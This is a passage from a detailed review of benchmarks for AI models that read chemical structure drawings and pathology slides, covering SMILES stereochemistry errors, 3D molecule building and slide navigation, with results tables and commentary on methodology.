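However, these questions test memory as well as writing. A model asked for the SMILES of quinine has to recall quinine's structure, while a model looking at a drawing does not. Comparing SMILES with systematic names helps to separate memory from writing, because a systematic name also describes which groups the molecule has and where they are attached. Models were worse at SMILES than at systematic names, which suggests that some of them could recall the structure but not write it in SMILES. They might instead have memorised the name as a phrase. With only 30 questions about names and SMILES together, the size of the gap is uncertain.

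On Hu and colleagues' harder questions, differences in the SMILES answers account for about 82% of the variation in the models' total scores. But questions that require a structure carry a large share of the points, so the total would closely follow those answers even if other skills mattered just as much.

Two results with later models suggest that the writing problem depends on the circumstances. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 could work out molecules from NMR spectra (laboratory measurements of a compound) supplied as text. When it was also given the SMILES of the starting material, it reached the correct structure on most or all attempts, even for the more complicated compounds. This is easier than writing a string from scratch because the starting material supplies much of it, but a model that could not handle the notation would still fail.

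The other result concerns Markush structures, which need an extended form of SMILES. Andonian and colleagues found that a short description of the required format raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on one set of drawings from 5.5% to 25.9%. The images were the same, so much of its initial failure came from the notation. The same description slightly lowered the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already using a standard format. A low score on an unusual notation is therefore weak evidence that a model misread the drawing.

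A cleaner test would be to ask a model for the same molecule in two forms, such as SMILES and a plain list of atoms and bonds. If the list were right and the SMILES wrong, the model would have made the error when writing the SMILES. If both contained the same wrong bond, the model would probably have misread the drawing.

### The newest models

None of the image-to-SMILES scores above comes from the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 families. The models in RxnExBench date from April 2026 or earlier, apart from any later updates by their developers, and newer ones may do much better.

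The nearest published result for the Claude 5 family covers a mixture of tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, lists an evaluation called "Organic chemistry, V2". According to AnotherWrapper's *Organic Chemistry* (2026), a public ranking of models, this evaluation combines problems about spectra, synthesis and images of structures, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 69.2% on it. A model could reach that score by being excellent at chemistry and mediocre at reading drawings, or the reverse. *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?* (2026) gives nine multimodal models a drawing but asks for a three-dimensional structure, which requires geometry as well as correct reading.

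## Stereochemistry, abbreviations and other drawing conventions

Chemists draw structures for other chemists and leave out whatever a trained reader can supply. A model that does not know the drawing conventions, or fails to apply them, can detect every line and letter in a drawing and still return the wrong molecule.

### What the reader has to supply

Chemists omit most hydrogen atoms, as in the drawing of ethanol, and the reader infers them from carbon's four bonds. A corner where two single lines meet is a carbon with two hydrogens. A model that must list every atom has to count these hydrogens, but a model that writes SMILES seldom does, because SMILES leaves them out too.

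Letters often stand for whole groups of atoms. "Ph" is a ring of six carbons (phenyl), "NMe₂" is a nitrogen with two methyl groups, and "Boc" is a group of 16 atoms, so one misread letter can change many atoms. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the specialist model DECIMER read "Ph" as "Pb", the symbol for lead, and replaced two carbon rings with two metal atoms.

Other marks show depth. A stereocentre is an atom, usually carbon, whose attached groups can be arranged in two mirror-image ways. Chemists draw a solid wedge to a group that points towards the viewer and a hashed wedge to one that points away. A wavy line means the arrangement is unknown or unspecified. Not every wedge marks a stereocentre, though. The central carbon in the molecule that DECIMER misread carries two chlorine atoms and two phenyl groups, and a carbon with two identical groups has no handedness. DECIMER added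 a handedness mark because the drawing contained wedges, but Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly left it out.

Some chemists use a bold line of constant width instead of a wedge. In some drawings it means that the bond points towards the viewer, but Yang and colleagues told models that the bond often lies in the plane of the page.

In the Markush structures used in patents, the letter R stands for any of several groups listed in the accompanying text. A bond that ends in the middle of a ring means a group can attach at any free position on the ring, and brackets marked n mean the part inside repeats.

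Metal atoms don't follow carbon's rule of four bonds, so a reader can't count their bonds as they would carbon's. A flat ring of five carbons can bind to a metal through its whole face, so a single line in the drawing may stand for five contacts. SMILES was designed for organic molecules, and *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?* points out that such bonds can be difficult to convert from SMILES into atomic positions.

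### Why handedness is hard to write down

SMILES records handedness with the marks @ and @@. These two strings both describe the same form of the amino acid alanine:

- `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O`
- `C[C@@H](C(=O)O)N`

The mark describes the stereocentre as seen from the neighbour written before it, here the methyl carbon at the start of the string. It is @ if the other three neighbours, in the order they are written, run anticlockwise, and @@ if they run clockwise. That order is hydrogen, nitrogen, acid carbon in the first string and hydrogen, acid carbon, nitrogen in the second. Swapping two neighbours in the written order reverses the direction, so the second string needs the opposite mark for the same molecule.

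The four neighbours of a stereocentre can be written in 24 orders in a SMILES string, of which 12 require @ and 12 require @@, so a solid wedge can become either mark. The model has to recognise the wedge, work out the arrangement in space and keep track of the order in which it writes the neighbours before choosing a mark. A mistake at any of these steps still gives a valid string. A model that picked marks at random would be right half the time for a molecule with one stereocentre, but only one time in 64 for a molecule with six.

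The chirality marks in SMILES, @ and @@, are hard to learn even without a picture. Li, Yoshikai and colleagues (2026), in *From Syntax to Semantics*, trained language models to convert one SMILES string for a molecule into the standard string for the same molecule. The models soon got most symbols right, but their accuracy on @ and @@ stayed between about 40% and 50% for more than 30,000 training steps, or over 60 million strings, before rising abruptly. Accuracy on the marks for double-bond geometry, / and \, improved smoothly from the start. Those marks depend only on the groups next to the double bond, whereas the right choice between @ and @@ can depend on the whole molecule, because the whole molecule determines the order in which its atoms are written in the standard string.

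Li and colleagues saw the same plateau in all three versions of their model and think model capacity alone is unlikely to explain it. But the versions had the same width and number of layers, so the experiment is weak evidence about much larger models. It does show that a model can learn the rule, since one version correctly converted 99.97% of the short strings with handedness marks after full training.

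A model that reads drawings shows a similar weakness. The 32-billion-parameter version of *MolSight*, the chemistry VLM built on Qwen3-VL, got 98.9% of molecules right when they had no stereochemical marks and 52.8% when they did. In one run, 726 of 810 errors concerned stereochemistry, and only 17 were invalid strings. The answers had an average Tanimoto similarity of 0.999 to the correct molecules, although only 83% were exactly right.

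The model that reached 98.9% received both the picture and a text file made from the drawing, with atom symbols, bonds and positions. When the developers trained the underlying Qwen model on this task without their added modules, it reached 46.0% with the text file alone and 50.0% with both the file and the picture. The contrast between the two groups of molecules is still large despite the extra help with atoms and bonds.

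### Drawings from recent journals

Yang and colleagues built MolRecBench-Wild to test how models handle drawings in recent research papers. It contains 5,029 structures from 820 papers. Annotators trained in chemistry marked each drawing with all that applied of 37 difficulty labels. Eighteen labels are visual, such as blur, coloured backgrounds and crossing bonds. The other 19 are chemical and include abbreviations, wavy bonds, metal-ligand bonds and bold bonds that show handedness. About 93% of the drawings have at least one label, and 42% have both visual and chemical labels.

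Models that could answer in three formats did so: SMILES, a simplified graph that lists the atoms and common types of bond, and a full graph that also includes unusual bonds and brackets.

| Model | SMILES | Simplified graph | Full graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolScribe (specialist) | 41.1% | 34.5% | – |
| MolNexTR (specialist) | 40.9% | 34.4% | – |
| GTR-Mol-VLM (specialist) | 40.4% | 35.2% | – |
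| DECIMER (specialist) | 22.8% | – | – |
| MolGrapher (specialist) | 20.3% | 22.8% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.1% | 15.7% | 13.0% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 25.6% | 6.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5 | 19.7% | 10.0% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o | 7.9% | 3.7% | 2.9% |

Even the best specialists got most of the drawings wrong. The generalists in the table all date from 2025 or earlier.

Yang and colleagues attribute the lower scores for graphs to the greater detail a graph requires, but the scoring may account for part of the drop. In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the bonds of a benzene ring "aromatic", where the drawing showed alternating single and double bonds. The scoring program marked this wrong, although both descriptions fit the same ring and the prompt listed "aromatic" as a permitted bond type. Benzene rings are so common that a model could lose many points this way. The SMILES scores also cover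 only the structures that SMILES can express, so the columns do not compare exactly the same drawings.

Yang and colleagues chose the drawings to cover the combinations of difficulties evenly, which gives harder drawings more weight, so MolScribe's score of 41% does not mean that it fails on 59% of the drawings in an ordinary journal. They found that GTR-Mol-VLM was less accurate on drawings with more difficulty labels, so the labels do capture real difficulty. But that analysis counts the labels without comparing them, so it doesn't show whether wedges, abbreviations or blurred images cause the most errors.

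### Valid notation for the wrong structure

*MarkushGrapher-2* reports separately how often a model's output was chemically valid and how often it was correct. One test set has 103 Markush structures, and another has 450 ordinary molecules from Japanese patents.

| Model | Markush: valid | Markush: correct | Ordinary: valid | Ordinary: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarkushGrapher-2 | 95% | 56% | 92% | 71% |
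| GPT-5 | 30% | 3% | 74% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 15% | 0% | 72% | 32% |

Faulty notation explains only part of GPT-5's low scores. On ordinary molecules, 55% of its answers were valid notation for the wrong structure. If its invalid answers had been valid and correct as often as the others, its score would have risen only from 19% to about 26%. On Markush structures, one in ten of its valid answers was correct.

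Invalid outputs also differ in whether they alert the user that the structure is missing. For one Markush structure, GPT-5 returned a message that it could not derive the notation unambiguously and a request for a clearer drawing or a structure file. DeepSeek-OCR once produced a long repetitive string followed by an essay on how to improve one's English writing, with no warning about the missing structure. Both outputs count as failures.

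Much of the specialist's success depends on reading the small pieces of text in a drawing. MarkushGrapher-2 reads them with a separate component that its developers trained on chemical images. Without the text from this component, the model's accuracy on the 103 Markush structures fell from 56% to 4%. The share with a correct backbone, the part of the structure that does not vary, fell from 80% to 39%. Even with the component, the model handled repeating groups correctly only 30.7% of the time on a set of 1,000 patent drawings, compared with 73–79% for the other variable features.

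These scores ignore handedness (stereochemistry). When the developers included it for the 1,000 patent drawings, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 70.8%. The drop is small because only 64 of the drawings (6.4%) contain stereochemistry. It corresponds to 25 drawings, so the model got the backbone right but the stereochemistry wrong on about four in ten of those 64.

### Building the molecule from the drawing

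*Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?*, published in December 2026, tests much newer models. In its benchmark, MOLDRAFT, a model is given a drawing and must produce a file with the 3D position of every atom, including the hydrogens. The model may write SMILES along the way, but only the final structure is scored.

Of the 300 drawings, 171 come from research papers, and most of these show metal complexes. Another 70 show natural products (molecules made by living things), and the researchers picked especially complex ones. They chose the remaining 59 to cover different arrangements of groups around a central atom. In all, 201 of the molecules contain a metal. The median size is 74 atoms with hydrogens and 39 without, so a model has to add many atoms that the drawing does not show.

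Each of nine models had tools to view the drawing, run code, look at its own structure from different angles, and adjust that structure with a physics program that moves atoms to lower-energy positions. It had no internet access and one attempt per molecule, with a limit of 100 calls to the model.

A separate program then checked the result in four steps:

1. The structure must contain the right number of atoms of each element.
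2. The bonds must match. The program estimates the strength of the bond between every pair of atoms, in both the model's structure and the reference, and allows no missing or additional bonds.
3. Each stereocentre must have the right handedness, and groups must lie on the correct sides of double bonds.
4. The ligands, which are the groups attached to a metal, must sit in roughly the right directions. The angles between them may differ from the reference by about 20° on average, and none by more than 60°.

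The program accepts any shape the molecule can twist into without breaking a bond. The table shows how often each model passed all four checks and how many of its 300 structures failed at each one. It leaves out missing answers and some technical failures.

| Model | All molecules | Natural products | Research papers | Wrong atoms | Wrong bonds | Wrong handedness | Wrong ligand geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
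| GPT-6 Astra | 85.0% | 88.6% | 82.5% | 9 | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80.7% | 85.7% | 77.2% | 14 | 6 | 14 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.0% | 84.3% | 56.1% | 25 | 5 | 8 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.7% | 87.1% | 52.6% | 29 | 19 | 13 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.0% | 67.1% | 54.4% | 35 | 17 | 26 | 32 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 52.3% | 55.7% | 45.0% | 78 | 7 | 26 | 27 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0% | 67.1% | 33.9% | 52 | 11 | 9 | 23 |
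| Kimi K3 | 47.7% | 52.9% | 42.1% | 81 | 14 | 13 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 26.3% | 34.3% | 15.2% | 136 | 19 | 18 | 18 |

GPT-6 Astra built 255 of the 300 molecules correctly, and GPT-6 Luna built 79. Only 30 molecules were built correctly by all nine models. On average, the models correctly built 68.7% of the smallest fifth of the molecules (18 to 51 atoms) and 42.8% of the largest fifth (108 to 202 atoms). GPT-6 Astra's rates were 94.9% and 75.8%.

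The structures from research papers were the hardest for every model, with a mean of 51.0%, compared with 69.2% for the natural products and 69.9% for the third group. They are also larger on average, and 156 of the 171 contain a metal, so the effects of size, metals and unfamiliar drawing styles are difficult to separate. Metals cannot be the whole explanation, because among 84 organic molecules without a metal, the models averaged 48.1% on the most complex quarter and 70–75% on each of the other quarters.

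The strongest models hardly differ on natural products. GPT-6 Astra got 62 of the 70 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 61, GPT-6.1 Sol 60 and Claude Opus 5 59. The large overall gap between GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude Opus models comes mostly from metal complexes.

### Misreading the drawing or misbuilding the molecule

A failure on MOLDRAFT does not always mean the model misread the drawing. For one rhodium complex, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a SMILES string and let the physics program adjust the structure freely. During the adjustment, one ligand moved to a different position on the metal, and the structure failed the ligand-angle check.

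The failure counts give a rough estimate of how often each model read the drawing correctly. Structures that failed only on ligand geometry had apparently passed the checks on atoms, bonds and handedness. Counting them as successes gives 276 of 300 (92%) for GPT-6 Astra and 236 (79%) for Claude Opus 5.5. This estimate is somewhat generous, because a drawing can also show how the ligands are arranged, and the program does not fully test handedness at metal atoms.

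Weaker models mostly failed at the first step. Of GPT-6 Luna's 221 failures, 136 had the wrong atoms. The instructions may have contributed, because they asked for "all explicit hydrogens". To a chemist, an explicit hydrogen is one that the drawing shows, but the program required the others as well. The failure counts do not separate missing hydrogens from other wrong atoms, so they do not show how much the wording lowered the scores. Even with this wording, 97% of GPT-6 Astra's structures had the right atoms. The researchers recommend clearer wording for future tests.

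A model can give a correct structure without reading every bond. Many of the natural products are well known, and a model that recognises one can recall its structure from training, even without internet access.

Small differences between models may also be due to chance. When the researchers ran GPT-6.1 Sol again with only the image viewer and the coding tool, it resolved 234 molecules instead of 242. It resolved 15 that it had missed the first time and missed 23 that it had resolved. Ordinary variation between attempts could easily produce that difference. GPT-6 Astra's lead of 13 molecules over GPT-6.1 Sol is based on one attempt per molecule.

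### Two bold bonds in malayamycin A

The natural product malayamycin A has six stereocentres, and seven of the nine models built it correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the two that failed, viewed the drawing and an enlargement of one part, then wrote a program that placed the atoms according to their positions in the image and recorded each wedge as a direction.

The program included the wedges at four of the six stereocentres. It gave no direction for the other two, although the drawing shows both directions with bold bonds, one to a nitrogen atom and one to a uracil ring. That left four possible molecules. GPT-6.1 Sol generated all four, calculated up to 50 shapes for each, and kept the molecule with the lowest energy.

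The four energies lay within 2.0 kilocalories per mole of one another, a small difference. The molecule that GPT-6.1 Sol kept was 1.9 kilocalories per mole lower in energy than the one in the drawing. It had the right atoms and bonds and five of the six stereocentres correct, but the carbon that carries the uracil ring had the opposite arrangement. Energy can only show which molecule is more stable, not which one the chemist drew. GPT-6 Astra read the bold bonds as pointing forward and got all six stereocentres right.

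GPT-6.1 Sol used the other wedges correctly, so it could evidently interpret wedge notation. But it mistakenly treated the two bold bonds as if they carried no information, and a sharper image might not have helped.

GPT-6.1 Sol made a more complete error with a perspective drawing of morphine, which shows the molecule as if seen at an angle. It read the wedges literally and built the mirror image, with all five stereocentres reversed. GPT-6 Sol made the same mistake. GPT-6.1 Sol had written a correct SMILES string for morphine during its attempt, but it never compared the string with the structure it had built.

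Some errors begin with a misread mark. In a drawing of a rhodium complex, GPT-6 Sol misread a methyl group next to a crowded "F₃C" label as another trifluoromethyl group. Claude Fable 5.1 mistook a hashed bond in the natural product aplysistatin for a solid wedge. It then checked its answer using the same misreading and confirmed the wrong structure. Checking the structure against the drawing again could have exposed this error, just as checking against the SMILES string could have exposed the one for morphine.

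## Reading pathology slides and finding the diagnostic tissue

Unlike most molecule drawings, a whole-slide image is too large for a model to view all at once in full detail. The model can see either the whole slide at a resolution too low to make out cells, or a few sharp patches that leave out most of the slide. It can therefore go wrong by looking in the wrong place as well as by misreading the tissue.

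### How much of a slide fits in view

A slide scanned at 0.25 micrometres per pixel might measure 100,000 × 80,000 pixels, covering an area 25 mm wide and 20 mm high. A cell nucleus 8 micrometres across spans 32 pixels, enough to show its shape and texture. If software shrinks the slide to a width of 1,000 pixels, the nucleus shrinks to a third of a pixel. A tumour 2 mm across still spans 80 pixels, so a model could detect an area of a different colour, but not individual cells.

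A larger input helps only a little. To fit GPT-6 Astra's limit of about 31 million pixels, the slide has to shrink by a factor of 16 in each direction, which leaves 2 pixels for the nucleus.

The alternative is to cut out patches at full resolution. Twenty patches of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels cover 0.25% of the slide. Part of every slide is empty glass, but even if tissue filled only a quarter of this one, the patches would show 1% of the tissue.

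Whether that is enough depends on how widespread the diagnostic tissue is. If it makes up a fraction f of the tissue and software picks n small patches at random, the chance that at least one of them lands on it is

1 − (1 − f)^n

Twenty randomly chosen patches have a 64% chance of including dead tissue (necrosis) that fills 5% of the slide's tissue, and a 2% chance of including a small metastasis that fills 0.1%. A model has to use the overview to do better.

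Liao and colleagues separate finding the diagnostic tissue from interpreting it. Suppose a model finds the tumour on 40% of slides and then names it correctly 90% of the time, but is right only 10% of the time when it misses the tumour. Its accuracy is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42%. Interpreting the tumour perfectly whenever it is found would raise this to 46%, while finding it on every slide would raise it to 90%.

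EviPathBench, a benchmark that appeared in July 2026, has separate tests for reading pathology slides and for finding the diagnostic tissue. Ten pathologists marked 17,135 routes through 1,822 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas. Each route has three nested boxes, at 2.5×, 10× and 40× magnification, with a written finding for each box and a conclusion for the whole route.

| Task | What the model receives | Best VLM | Pathologists |
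|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the finding that fits a patch | One patch, four findings | 63.5% | 93.6% |
| Choose the patch that fits a finding | One finding, four patches | 67.7% | 92.3% |
| Find a described region | A whole slide and a description | Overlap below 0.09 | – |
| Choose the conclusion | Three written findings, no image | 93.4% | 96.6% |

### Interpreting tissue that a pathologist has chosen

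Gemini-3-Flash, from December 2025, had the best score on both matching tasks. GPT-5.2, from the same month, scored 52.2% and 61.0%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The four options always came from the same organ and magnification, so a model could not rule out an option for describing the wrong organ. Liao and colleagues also chose findings with clearly different wording, so near-identical options do not explain why the models trail pathologists by so much. The exact size of the gap is less certain. On a subset of 1,071 questions with options chosen by the same method, Gemini-3-Flash scored 73.3% at matching a patch to a finding.

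Most models did best on patches at 40×, which show individual cells. Gemini-3-Flash chose the right finding for 64.6% of patches at 40× and 57.3% at 2.5×. A search for diagnostic tissue starts at low magnification, where the models are least accurate.

Two specialist pathology models, Patho-R1 and Quilt-LLaVA, chose the right finding 20.2% and 7.0% of the time, both below the 25% expected from random guessing. A score as far below chance as 7% suggests unusable replies rather than misread tissue.

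Newer closed models do much better when experts choose the images. *CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 436 cases from a teaching collection for trainee pathologists. Four pathologists had selected the views of each case, usually about five, from low to high magnification, so a wrong answer cannot be explained by a failure to find the diagnostic tissue. The model had to choose among ten diagnoses, which included the diseases most easily confused with the right one.

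Zhang and colleagues asked each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, with an average accuracy of 78.3%. It was right in all ten orders for 61.7% of the cases. In the other 38.3%, it was right about 43% of the time ((78.3 − 61.7) / 38.3 = 0.43). For many of those cases, whether the model gave the right diagnosis depended on the order of the options.

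When the four closed models were wrong, they chose well-known lookalikes disproportionately often. On 178 cases where the options included a lookalike, they chose it in 33–45% of their wrong answers. That share would have been 14.7% if their wrong answers had been spread evenly over the options.

In a separate task, the closed models made a more serious kind of error, labelling between 10.3% and 33.6% of the malignant or pre-invasive cases as benign or as having no tumour. Sonnet 5.5's rate for this error was 11.4%, but it was 21.6% on 800 further cases from published atlases, where its average accuracy on the ten-option questions also fell to 68.5%. Zhang and colleagues had expected the atlas cases to be easier, because authors choose typical pictures for an atlas. The atlas images may be poorer reproductions, but the questions' wrong options also differ, and the test cannot separate the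 two effects.

The closed models seemed better at checking single findings than at naming the disease. They correctly judged 83.2–93.2% of statements about tissue structure and cells, where guessing gives 50%. The images contributed only 10 to 20 points, because the models could guess well from the text alone. The answer key also came from the diagnosis, not the image, so a model that has recognised the disease can confirm its textbook features without seeing them.

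Perfect accuracy may be impossible on this test, because Zhang and colleagues expect only 194 of the 436 cases to be fully diagnosable from tissue with the standard stain. For most of the others, a pathologist would usually order further tests to confirm the exact disease.

It is unclear how well models combine several views. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of removing all but the most magnified view, but only on open-weight models. A case counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly in every order. On the teaching cases, removing the other views changed scores by between −7.1 and +2.1 points, while removing the line of text naming the organ lowered scores by up to 9.4 points. On atlas cases with at least three views, the extra views mattered about as much as the organ.

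### Reasoning from written findings

In EviPathBench's last task, models read the three findings from a route and choose the matching conclusion. The best model scored 93.4%, close to the pathologists' 96.6%. Liao and colleagues conclude that combining evidence is no longer the bottleneck once models are given that evidence.

The task may be easier than that suggests. The same pathologist wrote the findings and the conclusion, so both may use the same words. Liao and colleagues took the wrong conclusions from other diagnostic routes for the same organ, and chose them because their wording was different. If the findings mention mucus and only one conclusion does, a model can pick that conclusion without knowing any pathology.

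The scores fit this explanation. InternVL2.5-8B, a small open-weight model, tied for first place and beat GPT-5.2 (89.2%) and Gemini-3-Flash (91.2%), although it chose the right finding for only about 40% of patches. On a subset of the questions, it scored 90.9% when given only the middle-magnification finding and 93.2% when given all three findings, so most questions required little combining of evidence. Liao and colleagues do not report a baseline that simply picks the conclusion sharing the most words with the findings. Such a baseline would show how much the wording alone reveals the answer. They caution that a high score on four-option questions does not mean a model is skilled at open-ended diagnosis.

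### Searching for a described region

To test guided search, Liao and colleagues gave a model a slide and a description of the tissue to find. The model could enlarge up to ten regions at the lowest magnification, seven at the middle one and five at the highest before returning the position of a box. The software made this box the same size as the pathologist's, so only its position could be wrong. At 10× and 40×, the model needed to search only inside the larger box the pathologist had marked one step earlier.

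The table shows the average overlap (intersection over union) with the pathologist's box over 150 searches.

| Method | 2.5× | 10× | 40× |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.086 | 0.059 | 0.066 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.041 | 0.089 | 0.068 |
| Qwen-3.5-Flash | 0.051 | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| Random region | 0.038 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| Centre of the permitted area | 0.065 | 0.247 | 0.283 |

An average of 0.09 could mean that a model was almost exactly right once in eleven searches and missed completely in the rest, or that its answer overlapped the correct area slightly every time. At 10×, even the best model did only slightly better than random choice.

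Always pointing at the centre, without using any information about the tissue, worked about three times as well as the best model at 10× and 40×. It works because the pathologists tended to mark the smaller box near the middle of the larger one, and the models did not use this pattern.

These scores probably understate how well the models recognise tissue. A description may fit several places on a slide, but only the boxes a pathologist marked count as correct. No pathologist took this test, so nobody knows what a good score would be. The models may also have had trouble with coordinates. Patho-R1 never returned a valid box. When GPT-5.2 was allowed to enlarge twice as many regions, its overlap at 2.5× fell from 0.086 to 0.006, far below the 0.038 of a random region. Even a poor search should match a random one, so GPT-5.2 may have returned the wrong coordinates or no valid box at all.

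### Searching for tumour without a description

A second test removed the problem of coordinates. The model only judged how suspicious each patch looked, and a program handled the rest, using 190 breast cancer slides:

1. The model scores every patch at 2.5×, and the program keeps the six most suspicious.
2. The program divides each of these into patches at 10×, the model scores them, and the program keeps three from each.
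3. The program repeats this at 40× and keeps two from each.

The search ends with at most 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 patches at high magnification. With Gemini-3-Flash, the program kept 52.2% of all tumour patches at 2.5×, 18.5% at 10× and 2.0% at 40×.

The last figure is very low partly because 36 patches can cover only a small part of a large tumour. On 45 of the slides, Liao and colleagues replaced the model with a perfect scorer that used the pathologists' outlines.

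| Scorer | 2.5× | 10× | 40× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect scorer | 67.1% | 24.7% | 3.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 54.8% | 19.9% | 2.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-Flash | 51.8% | 18.5% | 2.1% |
| Random choice | 30.7% | 9.2% | 0.9% |

At 40×, Gemini-3-Flash reached about three quarters as many tumour patches as the perfect scorer. When the program could keep up to 150 patches, Qwen-3.5-Flash reached 6.25% of the tumour patches and the perfect scorer reached 8.26%, also a ratio of about three quarters.

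A pathologist can diagnose a tumour without inspecting every part of it, so it would be more informative to know how often at least one of the 36 patches contained tumour. Liao and colleagues do not report this. These slides are also fairly easy to search. Random choice found almost a third as many tumour patches as the perfect scorer, so tumour must fill much of the tissue.

Liao and colleagues call the search for evidence the main bottleneck, but their results support this less clearly than the headline figures suggest. The guided search was poor, though partly for reasons unrelated to tissue, and the unguided search came fairly close to its limit. The same models were also far behind pathologists at interpreting patches that needed no search.

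### How GPT-5 navigates a slide

EviPathBench never asks a model to carry out a whole diagnosis, from search to answer. Buckley and colleagues tested this with GIANT, a method that lets a generalist model explore a slide without any extra training:

1. Software shrinks the slide to an overview about 1,000 pixels long and adds guide marks along both axes.
2. The model receives the overview and the question. It writes down its reasoning and gives the position, width and height of a region it wants to see.
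3. Software cuts this region from the full-resolution slide and, if necessary, shrinks it to 1,000 pixels on its longer side. A small region therefore stays sharp, while a large one loses detail.
4. The new image joins the conversation, and the model chooses the next region. After at most 20 steps it has to answer.

The table shows how GPT-5 using GIANT compares with other systems on two of the five parts of MultiPathQA. Random guessing would score 3.3% when choosing among the 30 cancer types and 25% on the pathologists' questions.

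| System | Input | Cancer type, from 30 | Pathologist-written questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TITAN | Whole slide | 88.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5 with GIANT | Regions it chose | 32.3% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5 | 30 small random patches | 15.5% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | Overview only | 9.2% | 50.0% |
| PathAgent | Whole slide | 9.3% | 44.5% |
| PathGen-LLaVA | 30 small random patches | 8.4% | 42.2% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | Up to 125 patches | 6.2% | 35.9% |
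| Patho-R1 | 30 small random patches | 5.4% | 43.8% |
| Quilt-LLaVA | 30 small random patches | 4.6% | 31.2% |
| SlideChat | Whole slide | 3.3% | 37.5% |

GPT-5 with GIANT did far better on cancer types than the conversational medical and pathology models. Several of these models scored close to chance, and SlideChat scored exactly at chance even though its training data came from the same archive as the test slides. Pathology training evidently did not carry over to a new kind of question.

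GPT-5 was far behind TITAN, which condenses a slide into one list of numbers and compares it with the names of the 30 cancers. TITAN cannot hold a conversation, so Buckley and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite each of the pathologists' questions as a choice between categories. On these, TITAN scored lower than GPT-5 with GIANT. It reached only 27.0% on prostate grades and 93.4% on organs, but its training data included the organ collection. TITAN's lead is largest when a slide has to be matched to a fixed list of broad categories, and some of that lead may come from the recognisable look of each hospital's slides.

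### Does it matter which regions the model chooses?

Buckley and colleagues attribute GIANT's gains to its deliberate choice of regions. To test this, they replaced each chosen region with a random one and left everything else the same. GPT-5's accuracy on cancer types fell from 32.3% to 26.5%, and its accuracy on the other four parts of the benchmark fell by 2.3 to 5.5 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but drops on all five parts make it likely that choosing regions deliberately has a small real benefit.

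Random regions still produced most of the gain, so showing GPT-5 more tissue in one conversation mattered more than choosing which regions to show. GPT-5 scored 9.2% from the overview alone. Adding twenty random regions raised its score by 17 points, and choosing the regions deliberately raised it by another 6.

A pathologist also compared the regions GPT-5 chose with random regions for 50 slides, without knowing which were which. The pathologist found GPT-5's regions more useful for 24 slides, the random ones more useful for 7, and saw no difference for 19. GPT-5's choices were thus somewhat better than random selection overall, but for about half of the slides they were no more useful than the random regions.

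Later work by some of the same researchers supports this. In *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology*, Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues (2026) varied the size, number and magnification of the patches that GPT-5 received. Many earlier studies had shown generalist models small, high-magnification patches one at a time and taken a majority vote of the answers. When GPT-5 received large patches at lower magnification, all together, its accuracy rose from 15.1% to 39.5% on cancer types and from 38.1% to 62.9% on organs. Both scores are higher than GIANT's, although GPT-5 did not navigate the slides. Halving the magnification quadruples the area of tissue that fits into a patch of the same size, and the arrangement of the tissue may matter more for these two tasks than the detail of single cells.

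Weihrauch and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated the gap between generalist and specialist models. But 39.5% is still 49 points below TITAN's score.

Buckley and colleagues also gave GPT-5 access to CONCH, an encoder that scores how well a pathology image matches a piece of text. GPT-5 could submit a region with a list of possible descriptions and see which fitted best. This raised its accuracy on organs from 54.1% to 63.7%, but lowered it on cancer types from 32.3% to 18.6%, a drop too large to put down to chance. Buckley and colleagues describe the overall change as minimal, which is true only of the average over all five parts.

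Buckley and colleagues suspect, based on GPT-5's written reasoning, that the model proposed wrong diagnoses and then used CONCH to confirm them. CONCH can only rank the descriptions it receives, so if the correct cancer is not among them, the best match is still wrong. The score then makes that match look like independent evidence.

A pathologist who reviewed 28 of GPT-5's attempts at open-ended diagnosis without the tool saw a similar habit. GPT-5 often settled on a diagnosis early and reinterpreted later findings to fit it. It also repeatedly described skin structures that were not there, diagnosed skin cancers too readily, and called the edges of benign tissue "margins", a term pathologists reserve for the cut edge of a surgical specimen. The paper gives no counts for these errors. Early fixation is especially harmful when a model chooses which regions to examine, because a mistaken first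 idea also influences those choices.

### Newer models with a few views

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and later models are much better at naming cancers. In November 2026, Ge and Qiu, in *One state, many questions*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol an overview of each slide and six random patches, each 256 micrometres wide. Six such patches cover less than 0.2% of the tissue on the median slide in their collection. Both models ran with low reasoning effort, so they may be capable of more.

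The table compares them with the score for always giving the most common answer and with classifiers that Ge and Qiu trained for each question.

| Question | Fixed answer | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer type, from 32 | 12% | 47.1% | 65.9% | 93.3% |
| Dividing cells: how active? | 61% | 64.1% | 77.9% | 77.0% |
| Tumour around nerves? | 53% | 58.6% | 71.0% | 78.0% |
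| Tumour in small vessels? | 60% | 50.4% | 61.5% | 68.6% |
| Necrosis? | 66% | 50.7% | 55.8% | 82.9% |

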